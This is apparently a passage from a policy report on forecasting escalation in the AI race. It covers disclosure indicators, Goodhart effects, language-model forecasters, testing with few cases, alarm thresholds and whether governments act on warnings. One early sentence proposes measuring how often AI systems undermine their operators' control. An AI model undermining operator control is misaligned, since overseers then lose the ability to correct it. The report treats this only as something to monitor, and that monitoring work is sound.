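
*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), sorts such data by who could realistically collect them. The paper proposes 14 measures of automated AI research and its effects. Outsiders could estimate the number of researchers at a company and how it divides its computing power. Governments could collect more sensitive figures in confidence, such as how often AI systems undermine their operators' control or how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. Governments could then protect each company's secrets by publishing only industry totals. But these totals would be of limited use to a monitor that forecasts one company at a time, because they might not change if one company halved its testing and another doubled it.

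Some companies have begun to publish more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to nearly the same data as its own risk staff. OpenAI has argued that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, and it published a second set of measures in November. These are useful starts, but figures from two companies that use different definitions don't form a consistent data series. Sarma and colleagues point out that each company has reasons not to disclose more than its competitors, so voluntary reporting may need an industry agreement or government help.

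Missing data can also be an indicator, such as when a company that has published a figure every two months stops doing so. But the company may have stopped only because the person who prepared the figure left, so a monitor should record the gap and ask for an explanation before treating it as a warning.

### When the people being watched know the measure

A measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it (Goodhart's law). AI tests already provide examples. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to Arena that differed substantially from the public release. In another case, OpenAI paid for the development of a mathematics test and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's score.

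Both cases involved a company that wanted to look more capable. Companies reporting to an AI race monitor could have reasons to look either more or less capable, since they may want investors to think they are ahead and regulators to think they are being careful. If a regulator limited the share of research that AI may lead, a company could have a person approve each project and report that humans led all of its research, without otherwise changing how the work was done.

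States could also manipulate the indicators. A government that knew outsiders were counting export bans could delay export licences instead of announcing a ban, and one that wanted to seem cooperative could agree to more meetings.

The best defence against manipulation is to prefer evidence that is hard or risky to fake. A power station is harder to fake than a press release, and false statements in a company's accounts could bring legal penalties. It also helps to measure the same thing in several ways, because a company would then have to falsify all the measures consistently. If a company reports that its testing time has not changed, but outside evaluators had fewer days with each new model than with the last, monitors should investigate the discrepancy.

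Some tests also work only if their questions stay secret. Sarma and colleagues recommend private sets of questions and tests that change every month, so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. This conflicts with the openness that Rød and colleagues want from conflict forecasters, because outsiders cannot check a test they have never seen. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and results immediately and release the questions once the test is retired. A later section discusses how publication might affect the rivals.

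## Turning indicators into forecasts and testing them on few cases

To make a forecast from an indicator, such as shorter safety testing or a new export ban, someone has to turn it into a probability, for example a 15% chance that a particular company will weaken its safety policy within six months. Conflict forecasters usually do this with statistical models. People monitoring the AI race would have too few past cases for that, so they would have to rely more on judgement. They would also have little evidence about whether their forecasts were accurate.

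| Method | What it needs | Can AI competition supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model fitted to past cases | Hundreds of past events, all recorded the same way | No |
| Weighted checklist | A base rate and a weight for each sign | Yes, but the weights would be judgements |
| Expert panel or forecasting tournament | Clear questions, many of them with known answers | Questions yes, answers slowly |
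| Prediction market | Clear questions and plenty of traders | Only for prominent events |
| Language model | Current news, plus test events that happened after its training | News yes, test events slowly |
| Average of several forecasts | Good forecasts that make different mistakes | Yes |

### Models, checklists and people

Mittermaier and colleagues tuned their models on about 4.4 million rows of data, each covering one grid square in one month. Violence was rare, but up to 17,500 rows recorded deaths. A simpler model needs less data. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, fitted a model with 11 inputs to 968 cases from 22 countries, of which 178 were escalations, or about 16 for each input. The count of safety-policy revisions earlier in this report has only two events. Almost any indicator can seem to explain both, so a model fitted to them would be useless for forecasting.

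Analysts can start a checklist with only a rough base rate and no other data from past cases. They assign each sign a likelihood ratio, then multiply the odds of escalation by the ratio of every sign that appears. Suppose the base rate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). A company cuts its testing time (ratio 3) and shortens the gap between releases (ratio 2). The odds become 0.25 × 3 × 2 = 1.5, a probability of 60%. But if both signs come from one decision to bring a launch forward, the second adds no information, and the odds are only 0.75, a probability of 43%. Checklists often exaggerate risk in this way because their signs tend to appear together.

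Expert panels can take such overlaps into account, but someone has to find out which experts forecast well. The Good Judgment Project won a large tournament on geopolitical questions by training its forecasters, putting them in teams, and grouping the best into elite teams of "superforecasters". It also improved the formula for combining their answers. All of this depended on a steady supply of questions with known answers.

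Forecasts about AI mostly lack that feedback. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, and nobody can yet check which researchers are right. A race monitor would do better to ask about the next quarter, so that it can regularly check forecasts against outcomes. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, because officials want to know how their choices would change the odds. For example, a panel could estimate the chance that a company weakens its policy if a rival releases a stronger model, and the chance if no rival does.

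Prediction markets turn similar judgements into a price. They could work for a prominent event, such as a new round of chip controls, but few people would trade on the wording of one company's safety policy. In such a small market, one trader could move the price with little money. An employee who knew about a planned change could also profit by trading on it, which would make the price more accurate but give the company a good reason to object.

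### Language models as forecasters

Language models are cheap to run and can process far more news than a panel. Nemkova tested two of them, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on predicting whether deaths in a country over 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. The models received only the country's name and the dates. The test had 660 cases, 30 for each country, of which 132 were escalations, a base rate of 20%.

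The table compares the two models with the 11-input statistical model and two simple rules. The rates are calculated from the results Nemkova published for three groups of countries.

| Forecaster | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always warn | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Warn if deaths are already rising | 33% | 20% | 29% |
| Statistical model | 59% | 34% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 66% | 24% |
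| GPT-4o | 52% | 39% | 25% |

In the seven countries with the least English-language news coverage per violent event, including Myanmar and Yemen, Llama warned in all 210 cases, but only 53 were escalations. In the four countries with the most coverage (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o gave no warnings in 120 cases and missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. The published figures imply that Llama gave the same answer in all 30 months for 18 of the 22 countries, and GPT-4o for 14, so their answers varied by country but hardly by month.

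When Nemkova added counts of violent events from the preceding months, the problem remained and both models did worse overall. Nemkova suspects that uneven news coverage in the training data is the cause but had no access to that data.

How a researcher prompts the model also matters. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave the same two models detailed evidence on five countries at war, covering 310 cases, of which 65 were escalations. Asked once, GPT-4o predicted one of the 65. The researchers then had it review its forecast using one of several strategies, such as comparing sources or giving more weight to recent evidence. Even when they chose the strategy at random, GPT-4o predicted 39. But only about 24% of its warnings were correct, barely above the base rate of 21%, so it was mostly just warning more often.

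Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. Neither study tested models that reason at length before answering. Still, anyone using a language model to monitor the AI race should check for the same fault. A model might rate one company as reckless and another as careful every quarter, whatever the companies did. The best models also come from the companies whose behaviour they would be forecasting, so a monitor should use models from several developers.

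Testing newer models on past events is difficult because they may have read about the outcomes. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided this by using the Middle East war that began in February 2026, after the models' training had ended. They chose 11 moments in the war's first days, gave the models only the news available at each one, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors and ambiguous signals, which is a large part of an AI race. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably work. A monitor therefore couldn't test a current model on OpenAI's policy change of April 2025, which leaves even fewer cases for testing.

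On general forecasting questions, the best AI systems have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The leading models scored better than the site's human crowd but clearly worse than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated from the trend that LLMs would match superforecasters in November 2026.

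It happened slightly sooner. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, took that back, noting that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

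Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the July result. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so people and machines answered different questions. It adds that many questions concerned weather, sport or finance, where quick access to data helps, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one was bound to do well by luck eventually. The company's *Not So Fast* argues that a sports database could settle even some questions meant to require judgement, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data, the superforecasters' score gives 57 judgement questions the same total weight as 521 questions about data series.

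*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems over the same season. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. But four of the professionals beat every individual AI system. A monitor of the AI race could reasonably use the best of these systems alongside a human panel. Its makers would still have to check how well each system forecasts AI competition, because the contest's general questions don't measure that.

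### What averaging adds

Averaging models has improved conflict forecasts modestly but fairly consistently. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports an earlier test of VIEWS on small grid squares, in which the ensemble had an AUC of 0.948, against 0.923 for the best single model in the comparison, and a precision-recall score of 0.277, against 0.245. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) combined separate models of why leaders lose power through coups and other irregular means, and the combination forecast better than any single model in it.

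Part of this gain is arithmetic. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40. The average forecast, 40%, has a squared error of 0.36. Under squared error, an equal-weight average can never do worse than its members do on average, so beating the average member is a weak test. The combined forecast can easily do worse than the best member, as in the first VIEWS competition, where the best individual models beat the combination of all the entries.

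Adding weak forecasters can hurt. In Wilson's contest, the ten best AI systems together finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, but all 274 together finished about 12 points behind. With so few past events, the makers of an AI monitor couldn't calculate reliable weights for different forecasting methods. They would do best to give equal weight to a few methods, such as a checklist, a human panel and two language models from different developers.

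### What a few cases can prove

Small samples are a problem even in conflict research. Nemkova and Indukuri tested whether matching the review strategy to the type of uncertainty worked better than choosing it at random. With 65 escalations, their test had only about a 7% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed, and a monitor of the AI race might have only three escalations to work with.

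Suppose a system runs for eight quiet quarters and never raises a false alarm. If its true false-alarm rate is *f* per quarter, the chance of that record is (1 − *f*)⁸. The highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of quiet quarters.

If a system raises no false alarms in eight quiet quarters, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 31% per quarter. A system with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect two-year record. Forty quiet quarters, or ten years, without a false alarm would lower the bound to about 7%.

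The same reasoning gives the lowest hit rate compatible with catching every event:

*h* = 0.05^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of events.

Catching three out of three is compatible with a true hit rate of only 37%.

| Quiet quarters, no false alarms | False-alarm rate could be as high as | Events, all caught | Hit rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 3 | 37% |
| 20 | 14% | 5 | 55% |
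| 40 | 7% | 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 5% | 14 | 81% |

With so few cases, a single mistake changes the bounds considerably. If the system raises one false alarm in eight quiet quarters instead of none, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate rises from 31% to 47%. If it catches two out of three events instead of all three, the lower bound on its hit rate falls from 37% to 14%.

These bounds matter because precision depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Suppose an event happens in 20% of quarters and the system catches 80% of them. All its warnings are correct if it never raises a false alarm, but only about 39% are correct if it raises one in 31% of quiet quarters. Eight quiet quarters are too few to distinguish between these two systems.

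The base rate is just as uncertain. Two safety-policy events in about ten company half-years suggest a rate of 20%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. The formulas also assume that quarters are independent. If one truce keeps the race calm for two years, those eight quarters contain much less information than eight independent ones.

### A testing plan

The second VIEWS competition is a good model for a fair test, because Hegre and colleagues published the task, the scoring method and the simple rules to beat before anyone knew the outcomes. The makers of a race monitor could do the same with six frontier developers. At the start of each quarter, they would publish the probability that each company will weaken its safety policy and cite rivals as a reason, and store a dated copy that nobody can change. After five years they would have 120 forecasts.

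The definition in an earlier section uses six-month periods. Switching to quarters doubles the number of forecasts but adds no events, so it helps more with measuring false alarms than with measuring hits. A base rate of 20% per half-year is about 10% per quarter, so the makers could expect around 12 events in five years. Because the base rate is so uncertain, the real number could be anywhere from two to more than thirty.

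The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is 20%, the expected score is 0.16 for a forecast of 20%, 0.20 for a forecast of 0%, and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

The benchmark assumes that the next quarter will resemble the last. In this invented example for one company, it forecasts a 10% chance of an event after a quiet quarter and a 30% chance after a quarter with an event.

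| Quarter | Event? | System's forecast | Squared error | Benchmark's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 4 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | 0.06 | | 0.23 |

The system looks far better than the benchmark, but almost all of its advantage comes from the third quarter. If the company had not changed its policy that quarter, the system would have scored 0.11 and the benchmark 0.01. With about 12 events in five years, two or three could determine which one scores better.

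The Brier score can also mislead when events are rare. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, HydraNet had the best precision-recall score for conflicts involving a state, but its Brier score was 0.009, worse than the 0.007 of a forecast of no change. Most map squares are peaceful, so small overestimates across them can worsen the score more than better detection of violence improves it. Forecasters should therefore also publish a list of hits, misses and false alarms.

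Anyone testing an AI monitor should choose the main score in advance. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) took two sets of forecasts from one simple model, each designed for a different score. The first set nearly matched the VIEWS ensemble on squared error. The second was the only forecast that consistently beat a prediction of no change on a score that also penalises getting the direction wrong. The organisers of the first VIEWS competition adjusted this direction-sensitive score after the launch, for sensible reasons. With only a dozen events, a change like that could decide whether an AI monitor passes.

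The makers should also forecast near misses, in which a company weakens its policy without mentioning rivals. Counting these would have at least doubled the earlier tally. Sarma and colleagues similarly support forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones in AI progress. Near misses need a separate score because a company may loosen a rule simply to save money, and a system that predicts such changes well may predict racing poorly.

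The makers will want to improve the system as they go, but they should name one version as official and test the others separately. If 20 worthless versions each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Keeping to one version is harder with language models because developers often replace them. A new model's forecasts are weak evidence of the old one's accuracy, so each replacement should start a new record.

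If forecasts begin in January 2027, the system's makers could commit to judging it at the end of 2031, and to closing or rebuilding it if its Brier score is no better than the benchmark's. They should also decide now what to do if the result is too close to call, which may well happen.

Even if everything goes to plan, five years is too short to settle some important questions. If the system catches nine of 12 events, its true hit rate could still be as low as 47%. Because the companies react to one another, several events may share a cause, which would make the real uncertainty larger. For a rarer event, such as a government crash programme, there may be no cases at all. Twenty quarters without a false alarm would put an upper limit of 14% on the false-alarm rate, but wouldn't show whether the system could detect such an event.

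A warning that worked also scores the same as a false alarm. If a company plans to loosen a rule but drops the plan after reading a forecast that gave the change a 60% chance, the forecast counts as a large error. The forecasters could ask the company afterwards, but it would have little reason to admit to the plan.

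## Setting the alarm threshold

An early-warning system might forecast a 15% chance that a company will weaken its safety policy. Someone has to decide in advance how high that probability must be to trigger an alarm. The threshold depends on how rare the event is and on the downsides and benefits of responding.

### One detector at different base rates

As earlier examples showed, precision falls as events get rarer. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

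precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table applies this to two alarms over 1,000 cases. The loose alarm has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, and the strict one has rates of 30% and 0.6%. PRIO's published forecasts achieved roughly these rates at their two thresholds.

| Base rate | Loose alarm: right alarms | Precision | Strict alarm: right alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
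| 15% | 105 of 135 | 78% | 45 of 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 70 of 102 | 69% | 30 of 35 | 85% |
| 1% | 7 of 42 | 17% | 3 of 9 | 34% |
| 0.2% | 1.4 of 36 | 4% | 0.6 of 6.6 | 9% |

The first row matches the share of countries that had an internal conflict in 2009, about 15%. The second matches the rough quarterly base rate for a company weakening its safety policy and citing rivals. The last is the monthly risk of a new conflict in a country that has been quiet for ten years. Although the forecasts are equally good in every row, the loose alarm goes from mostly right in the first row to almost always wrong in the last.

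Even these figures overstate how well a detector of new events would perform, because PRIO's hits included wars already under way. At the rates Fearon and Laitin's model achieved on new conflicts alone, only about 2% of alarms would be correct if the base rate were 1%.

### When acting is worth the cost

Suppose a town can salt its roads for $1,000, and a freeze on unsalted roads would cause $6,000 of damage. If salt always works, the town should use it whenever the chance of a freeze is above one in six, or about 17%.

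Political responses are less reliable than salt, so the rule also needs the share of the harm that the response would prevent. An official should act when

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*eH*),

where *p* is the probability of the event, *H* the harm it would do, *e* the share of that harm the response prevents on average, and *C* the cost of responding. If the cost is 1, the harm is 50 and the response prevents a fifth of it, the bar is 1 / (0.2 × 50), or 10%. If the response prevents only a tenth, the bar is 20%.

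At a 1% base rate, the loose alarm's precision of 17% clears the first bar but not the second. The strict alarm clears both, but the totals per 1,000 cases show that it is not always the safer choice.

| | Loose alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of responding to every alarm | 42 | 9 |
| Harm avoided if the response prevents a fifth | 70 | 30 |
| Net saving | 28 | 21 |
| Harm avoided if the response prevents a tenth | 35 | 15 |
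| Net saving | −7 | 6 |

With the better response, the loose alarm saves more even though five in six of its alarms are false. Switching from the strict alarm to the loose one adds about 33 alarms, of which four (12%) are right. That is just above the 10% bar, so the extra alarms are worth acting on. An official should therefore keep lowering the threshold until the least certain alarm is only just worth acting on. Aiming for the highest precision would leave the threshold too high.

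The rule works only if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. PRIO's probabilities, for example, were too low, so a 50% threshold missed most conflicts. The makers of a monitor should check its probabilities against outcomes and move the threshold if the probabilities are consistently too high or too low.

The rule also gives absurd results if someone enters a large enough harm. Raising *H* from 50 to 5,000 lowers the bar from 10% to 0.1%, where almost any forecast justifies the response. Nobody has measured the harm from an escalating AI race, so people for or against acting could pick a number that supports their view. The officials who will receive the warnings should agree on the numbers before the first alarm.

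### A scale of responses

An alarm that prompts a phone call needs a very different threshold from one that halts training. The table uses invented numbers and assumes the event would cause 1,000 units of harm.

| Response to a warning about one company | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Beats doing nothing above | Beats the next cheaper response above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call and ask for an explanation | 1 | 2% | 5% | – |
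| Send in outside inspectors | 5 | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| Delay the next release | 50 | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Halt training of new models | 300 | 50% | 60% | 83% |

The last column matters most when an official can choose only one response. At a probability of 60%, a halt prevents 300 units of harm on average but also causes 300, so it has no net benefit. Delaying the next release prevents 120 units and causes 50. The halt becomes the better choice only above 83%.

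Calls and inspections can also change the forecast. Suppose the probability is 15% and inspectors find that the company has cut its testing time, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 4. The probability rises to 41%, enough to justify delaying the release. If they find nothing, the probability falls. The table leaves out the value of this evidence, so it understates the case for calls and inspections.

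A new AI monitor would have to stay near the bottom of such a scale for years. Even after eight quiet quarters without a false alarm, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31%. At that rate, with a 70% hit rate and a 10% base rate, only 20% of its alarms would be right. That is enough to justify a call or an inspection, but not a delay or a halt.

Humanitarian agencies already tie responses to thresholds in this way. HCSS's *Conflict Early Warning Systems Annex* (2022) describes a scheme in which the United Nations humanitarian office agrees on funding in advance and releases it as soon as risk reaches a set level. The scheme covers countries including Somalia, Ethiopia and Bangladesh, and pays for cash grants, livestock feed and health kits. The lead time ranges from about 12 days for floods to several months for droughts.

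EUISS, the EU's security research institute, draws on flood and storm warnings to argue that organisations should first decide which early actions they could take and then choose their forecasting tools. Many instead build a team of data analysts without defining what the models are for. Sweijs and Teer would likewise give decision-makers who are debating a warning a list of possible interventions. Triggers that governments and AI companies have agreed on in advance are covered in a later section.

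### How conflict economists set the balance

Mueller and Rauh used their forecasts to calculate which threshold would have kept the total cost of interventions and outbreaks lowest from 2005 to 2020. In their model, a policymaker tries to prevent conflict by intervening in every peaceful country whose risk for the coming month is above the threshold. Each intervention costs $1 billion a month, whether or not the country was in danger, and each outbreak costs $100 billion.

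If an intervention prevents a looming outbreak one time in four, the best cutoff is 4.7%, and the policymaker intervenes in about 25 countries a month. If it works one time in twenty, the best cutoff is close to 20%, with about ten interventions a month. The simple rule above gives 4% and 20%, so the full model adds little on this point.

Forecasts make a large difference to the cost of prevention. Outbreaks follow only about 3% of peaceful months, so a policymaker who intervened everywhere would act about 33 times in vain for each real outbreak. In Mueller and Rauh's example, an outbreak would have followed about 16% of the interventions guided by forecasts. Most interventions would still have been unnecessary, but prevention would have saved money overall. In their journal article, the savings come to $13 trillion if interventions are effective and over $1 trillion if they are relatively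 ineffective.

Those totals depend on a generous assumption about damage. In the 2021 version, a single death after one quiet month counts as an outbreak that costs $100 billion. Mueller and Rauh cite a World Bank estimate that Syria's war cost $226 billion in lost output from 2011 to 2016, and few outbreaks become a war like Syria's. If the average outbreak cost $10 billion, the simple rule's bar for effective interventions would rise from 4% to 40%.

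In an earlier model with even lower precision, the benefits of prevention still exceeded its costs in all three scenarios. *How Much Is Prevention Worth?* (Mueller 2017) simulated a system that would intervene in about five high-risk countries a year. Only about 11% of such countries enter armed conflict or civil war within a year, so nearly nine in ten interventions would go to countries that would have stayed peaceful anyway.

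| | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the risk of escalation | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Cost per intervention per year | $1 billion | $500 million | $100 million |
| Growth lost in a year of civil war | 2.5 points | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| Average net benefit per year | $4.8 billion | $33.3 billion | nearly $70 billion |

Mueller had some evidence for the growth losses but had to assume how well prevention works, because nobody had measured it. The results therefore show what would have to be true for prevention to save more than it costs. A later model for the British Foreign Office, described in *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model* (Ruggieri and Mueller, 2022), put the expected savings at $26 billion a *month*, more than nine times the earlier model's neutral estimate. The two models simulate different policies, but a gap that large is still a reason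 to distrust the exact figure in either.

#### Acting early or waiting

A policymaker can also wait and try to calm a crisis after it starts. In *If You Only Have a Hammer*, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) model a policymaker who repeatedly faces the same risk and can act early or late each time. They find that being able to de-escalate later weakens the case for prevention.

An invented example shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis that would cost 50, and early action costs 1 and halves that chance. Early action saves 2.5 on average, so it is worthwhile. Now suppose a late response costing 5 would prevent 80% of the harm. A crisis would then cost only 15, including the response, and early action would save just 0.75 on average, which is less than it costs, so waiting is cheaper.

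In the same model, however, prevention makes de-escalation more worthwhile, presumably because the peace that de-escalation restores is then more likely to last. The benefits of prevention also depend heavily on using forecasts systematically. Mueller and colleagues estimate that having a forecast is worth more than 60% of GDP.

For AI, the choice of alarm threshold depends on whether late action would work. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded. A warning about the release of a downloadable model should therefore have a lower threshold.

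#### The $103 estimate

At the 2025 workshop in Brussels, officials heard that $1 spent on conflict prevention can save up to $103. Schvitz and colleagues repeat the figure in their report without giving the assumptions behind it. The figure comes from *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), a working paper published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

The paper sorts countries into 12 stages of risk and calculates how often they move between stages. It assumes that prevention makes moves towards violence less likely and moves towards peace more likely. Prevention returns $26 to $75 per dollar in countries without recent violence. The $103 return applies to high-risk countries with recent violence, which officials already know are dangerous.

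These returns depend on governments acting within a quarter of the forecast, and on prevention costing $3 per person per year plus an amount that rises with the expected number of deaths. The model counts each death as a loss of $900,000 and discounts future gains by 4% a year. The benefits include the economic growth that a war would have destroyed. Without that growth, returns are "markedly lower", and in the most pessimistic scenario prevention pays in only four of the 12 stages.

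The paper is also inconsistent about how effective prevention is. The main text assumes 10%, but the appendix attributes the main results to a scenario that assumes 5%.

The cost of $3 per person looks low compared with the paper's own evidence. Mueller and colleagues found that conflict deaths fell by about 9% after a government's budget balance improved by at least 1.5% of GDP more than forecast, which is close to the effect their model assumes. An improvement of that size would cost about $10 per person in Chad and $100 in Libya. If the benefits stayed the same, a return of $75 would fall to a little over $22 in Chad and a little over $2 in Libya. These returns are probably underestimates, since the money would do other good too, but they are far below $103.

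### Whether false alarms erode trust

The calculation so far includes only the wasted response from a false alarm. A false alarm may also make people less likely to act on the next warning, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. If each false alarm does damage to trust worth *t*, the bar rises to (*C* + *t*) / (*eH* + *t*). In the earlier example with a 10% bar, if *t* equaled *C*, the cost of the response, the bar would rise to 18%.

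The best-known experiment, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), gave participants an overnight temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt a town's roads. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads unsalted and the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm.

An experiment with freezing forecasts and 354 participants found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Participants made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, but also when they were very rare. One likely reason is that a system with almost no false alarms also gives no warning on many nights when the risk is worth acting on. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant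 difference, but adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led participants to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

Evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and found that the local share of false warnings did not predict whether people took protective action. The casualty data record actual harm but don't show why people failed to take shelter, and the survey respondents may not have remembered or reported their behavior accurately.

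In some places, repeated false alarms can destroy trust. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a small American town whose evacuation alarm kept going off without cause. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

The wording of a warning may matter as much as the number of false alarms. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports an experiment in which people chose between paying to avoid a possible loss and taking the risk. Some received a flat recommendation and others a probability. Flat recommendations were better at keeping people on the course they would have chosen without a forecast, while probabilities were better at persuading them to change it. A flat recommendation to change course sounded certain, so it lost credibility when it proved wrong.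 Giving both captured most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the risk led to the recommendation did not adequately substitute for stating the risk.

Most officials usually do nothing about a rival's AI programme or a company's testing schedule, so a warning meant to change that should include the probability and the recommended response, such as "a 17% chance, which is enough for an inspection". It should also say that about five in six warnings at this level will be false, so that officials don't take the first quarter without an incident as proof that the system has failed.

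These findings may not transfer well to political leaders. Participants in the salting experiment faced the same choice many times, knew the costs and soon learned whether the advice had been right. A head of government may receive only a few serious warnings a year, each about a different danger, and may never find out which were false. Some warnings, like the one about Lesotho in 2014, count as false only under the definition used to score them. Leaders also have advisers who can check a warning, and political reasons to ignore one they believe.

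*Warning Without Response*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, cites limited political will, institutional inertia and fragmented accountability as the reasons early warnings go unheeded. If those are the main obstacles, a higher threshold would miss more events without making officials much more likely to respond. The makers of an AI monitor should therefore find out why officials ignored a warning before raising the threshold to win back their trust.

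## What governments have done with conflict warnings

Governments have paid for conflict early warning for decades, but there is little evidence that the warnings changed what governments did. The evidence gets weaker with each of the four levels of uptake: a government funds a warning system, officials read its output, the output changes a decision, and the decision changes what happens.

| Level of uptake | How much evidence exists | What it consists of |
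|---|---|---|
| Funded | Plenty | Budgets, contracts, published systems |
| Read | Some | Official procedures, interviews, a survey |
| Changes a decision | Little | Case studies |
| Changes the outcome | Almost none for war, some for floods | Disputed cases, a few measured aid schemes |

The last level is hard to show because when a war is prevented, the warning looks like a false alarm. *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace* (Bressan, 2024), a study for the EU's security research institute, points out that when a crisis doesn't happen, nobody believes it was imminent or that prevention made the difference.

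Researchers could test whether prevention works by comparing countries that received help after a warning with similar ones that did not, but this could take decades. Suppose a fifth of the countries a system flags would go to war within a year without help, and help halves that risk. Researchers would need about 200 cases with help and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A system that flags ten countries a year would take 40 years to produce that many cases, and governments would have to leave half of those countries without help.

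That leaves case studies, which are easy to choose badly. Uppsala University's *Agenda, Monday 15 June (Stockholm)*, the programme of a 2026 conference on data and peace, describes success stories of atrocity prevention as "often anecdotal", with a few cases coming up repeatedly. Studies of failure usually start with a disaster and look back for warnings, so they leave out the warnings that leaders were right to ignore.

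### Who uses the systems

The EU has one of the most developed procedures. Each year, officials combine the Global Conflict Risk Index with intelligence and other assessments to produce a list of 20 cases. Senior managers choose ten of them as priorities, weighing the EU's interests and influence as well as the risk. Specialists then analyse each of the ten countries and propose preventive measures. Each country stays under review for more than two years.

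This is good evidence that officials read the forecasts. According to Bressan, analysts find the index a largely objective basis for arguing for prevention, and the yearly routine gets staff into the habit of thinking about prevention. But the recommendations usually come with no extra budget, and the EU's country teams don't have to follow them, only report what they did.

The EU keeps its list of priority countries secret, so outsiders can't check whether its spending follows its own warnings. They can compare spending with public warnings, and the match is poor. Despite warnings before 2008 of war in Georgia, the EU increased spending on crisis prevention there only after the war began. Bressan found no serious preventive effort in Mali before the 2012 crisis or in Burkina Faso before 2015. Most of the money that the EU and its member states label as prevention goes to managing crises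 that have already started.

Member states also disagree about which countries belong on the list. PeaceLab's *Better Early Than Sorry* (2019) called for a way to reconcile their views. It also noted that Germany and the Netherlands, which have their own warning systems, had started a European forum on early warning.

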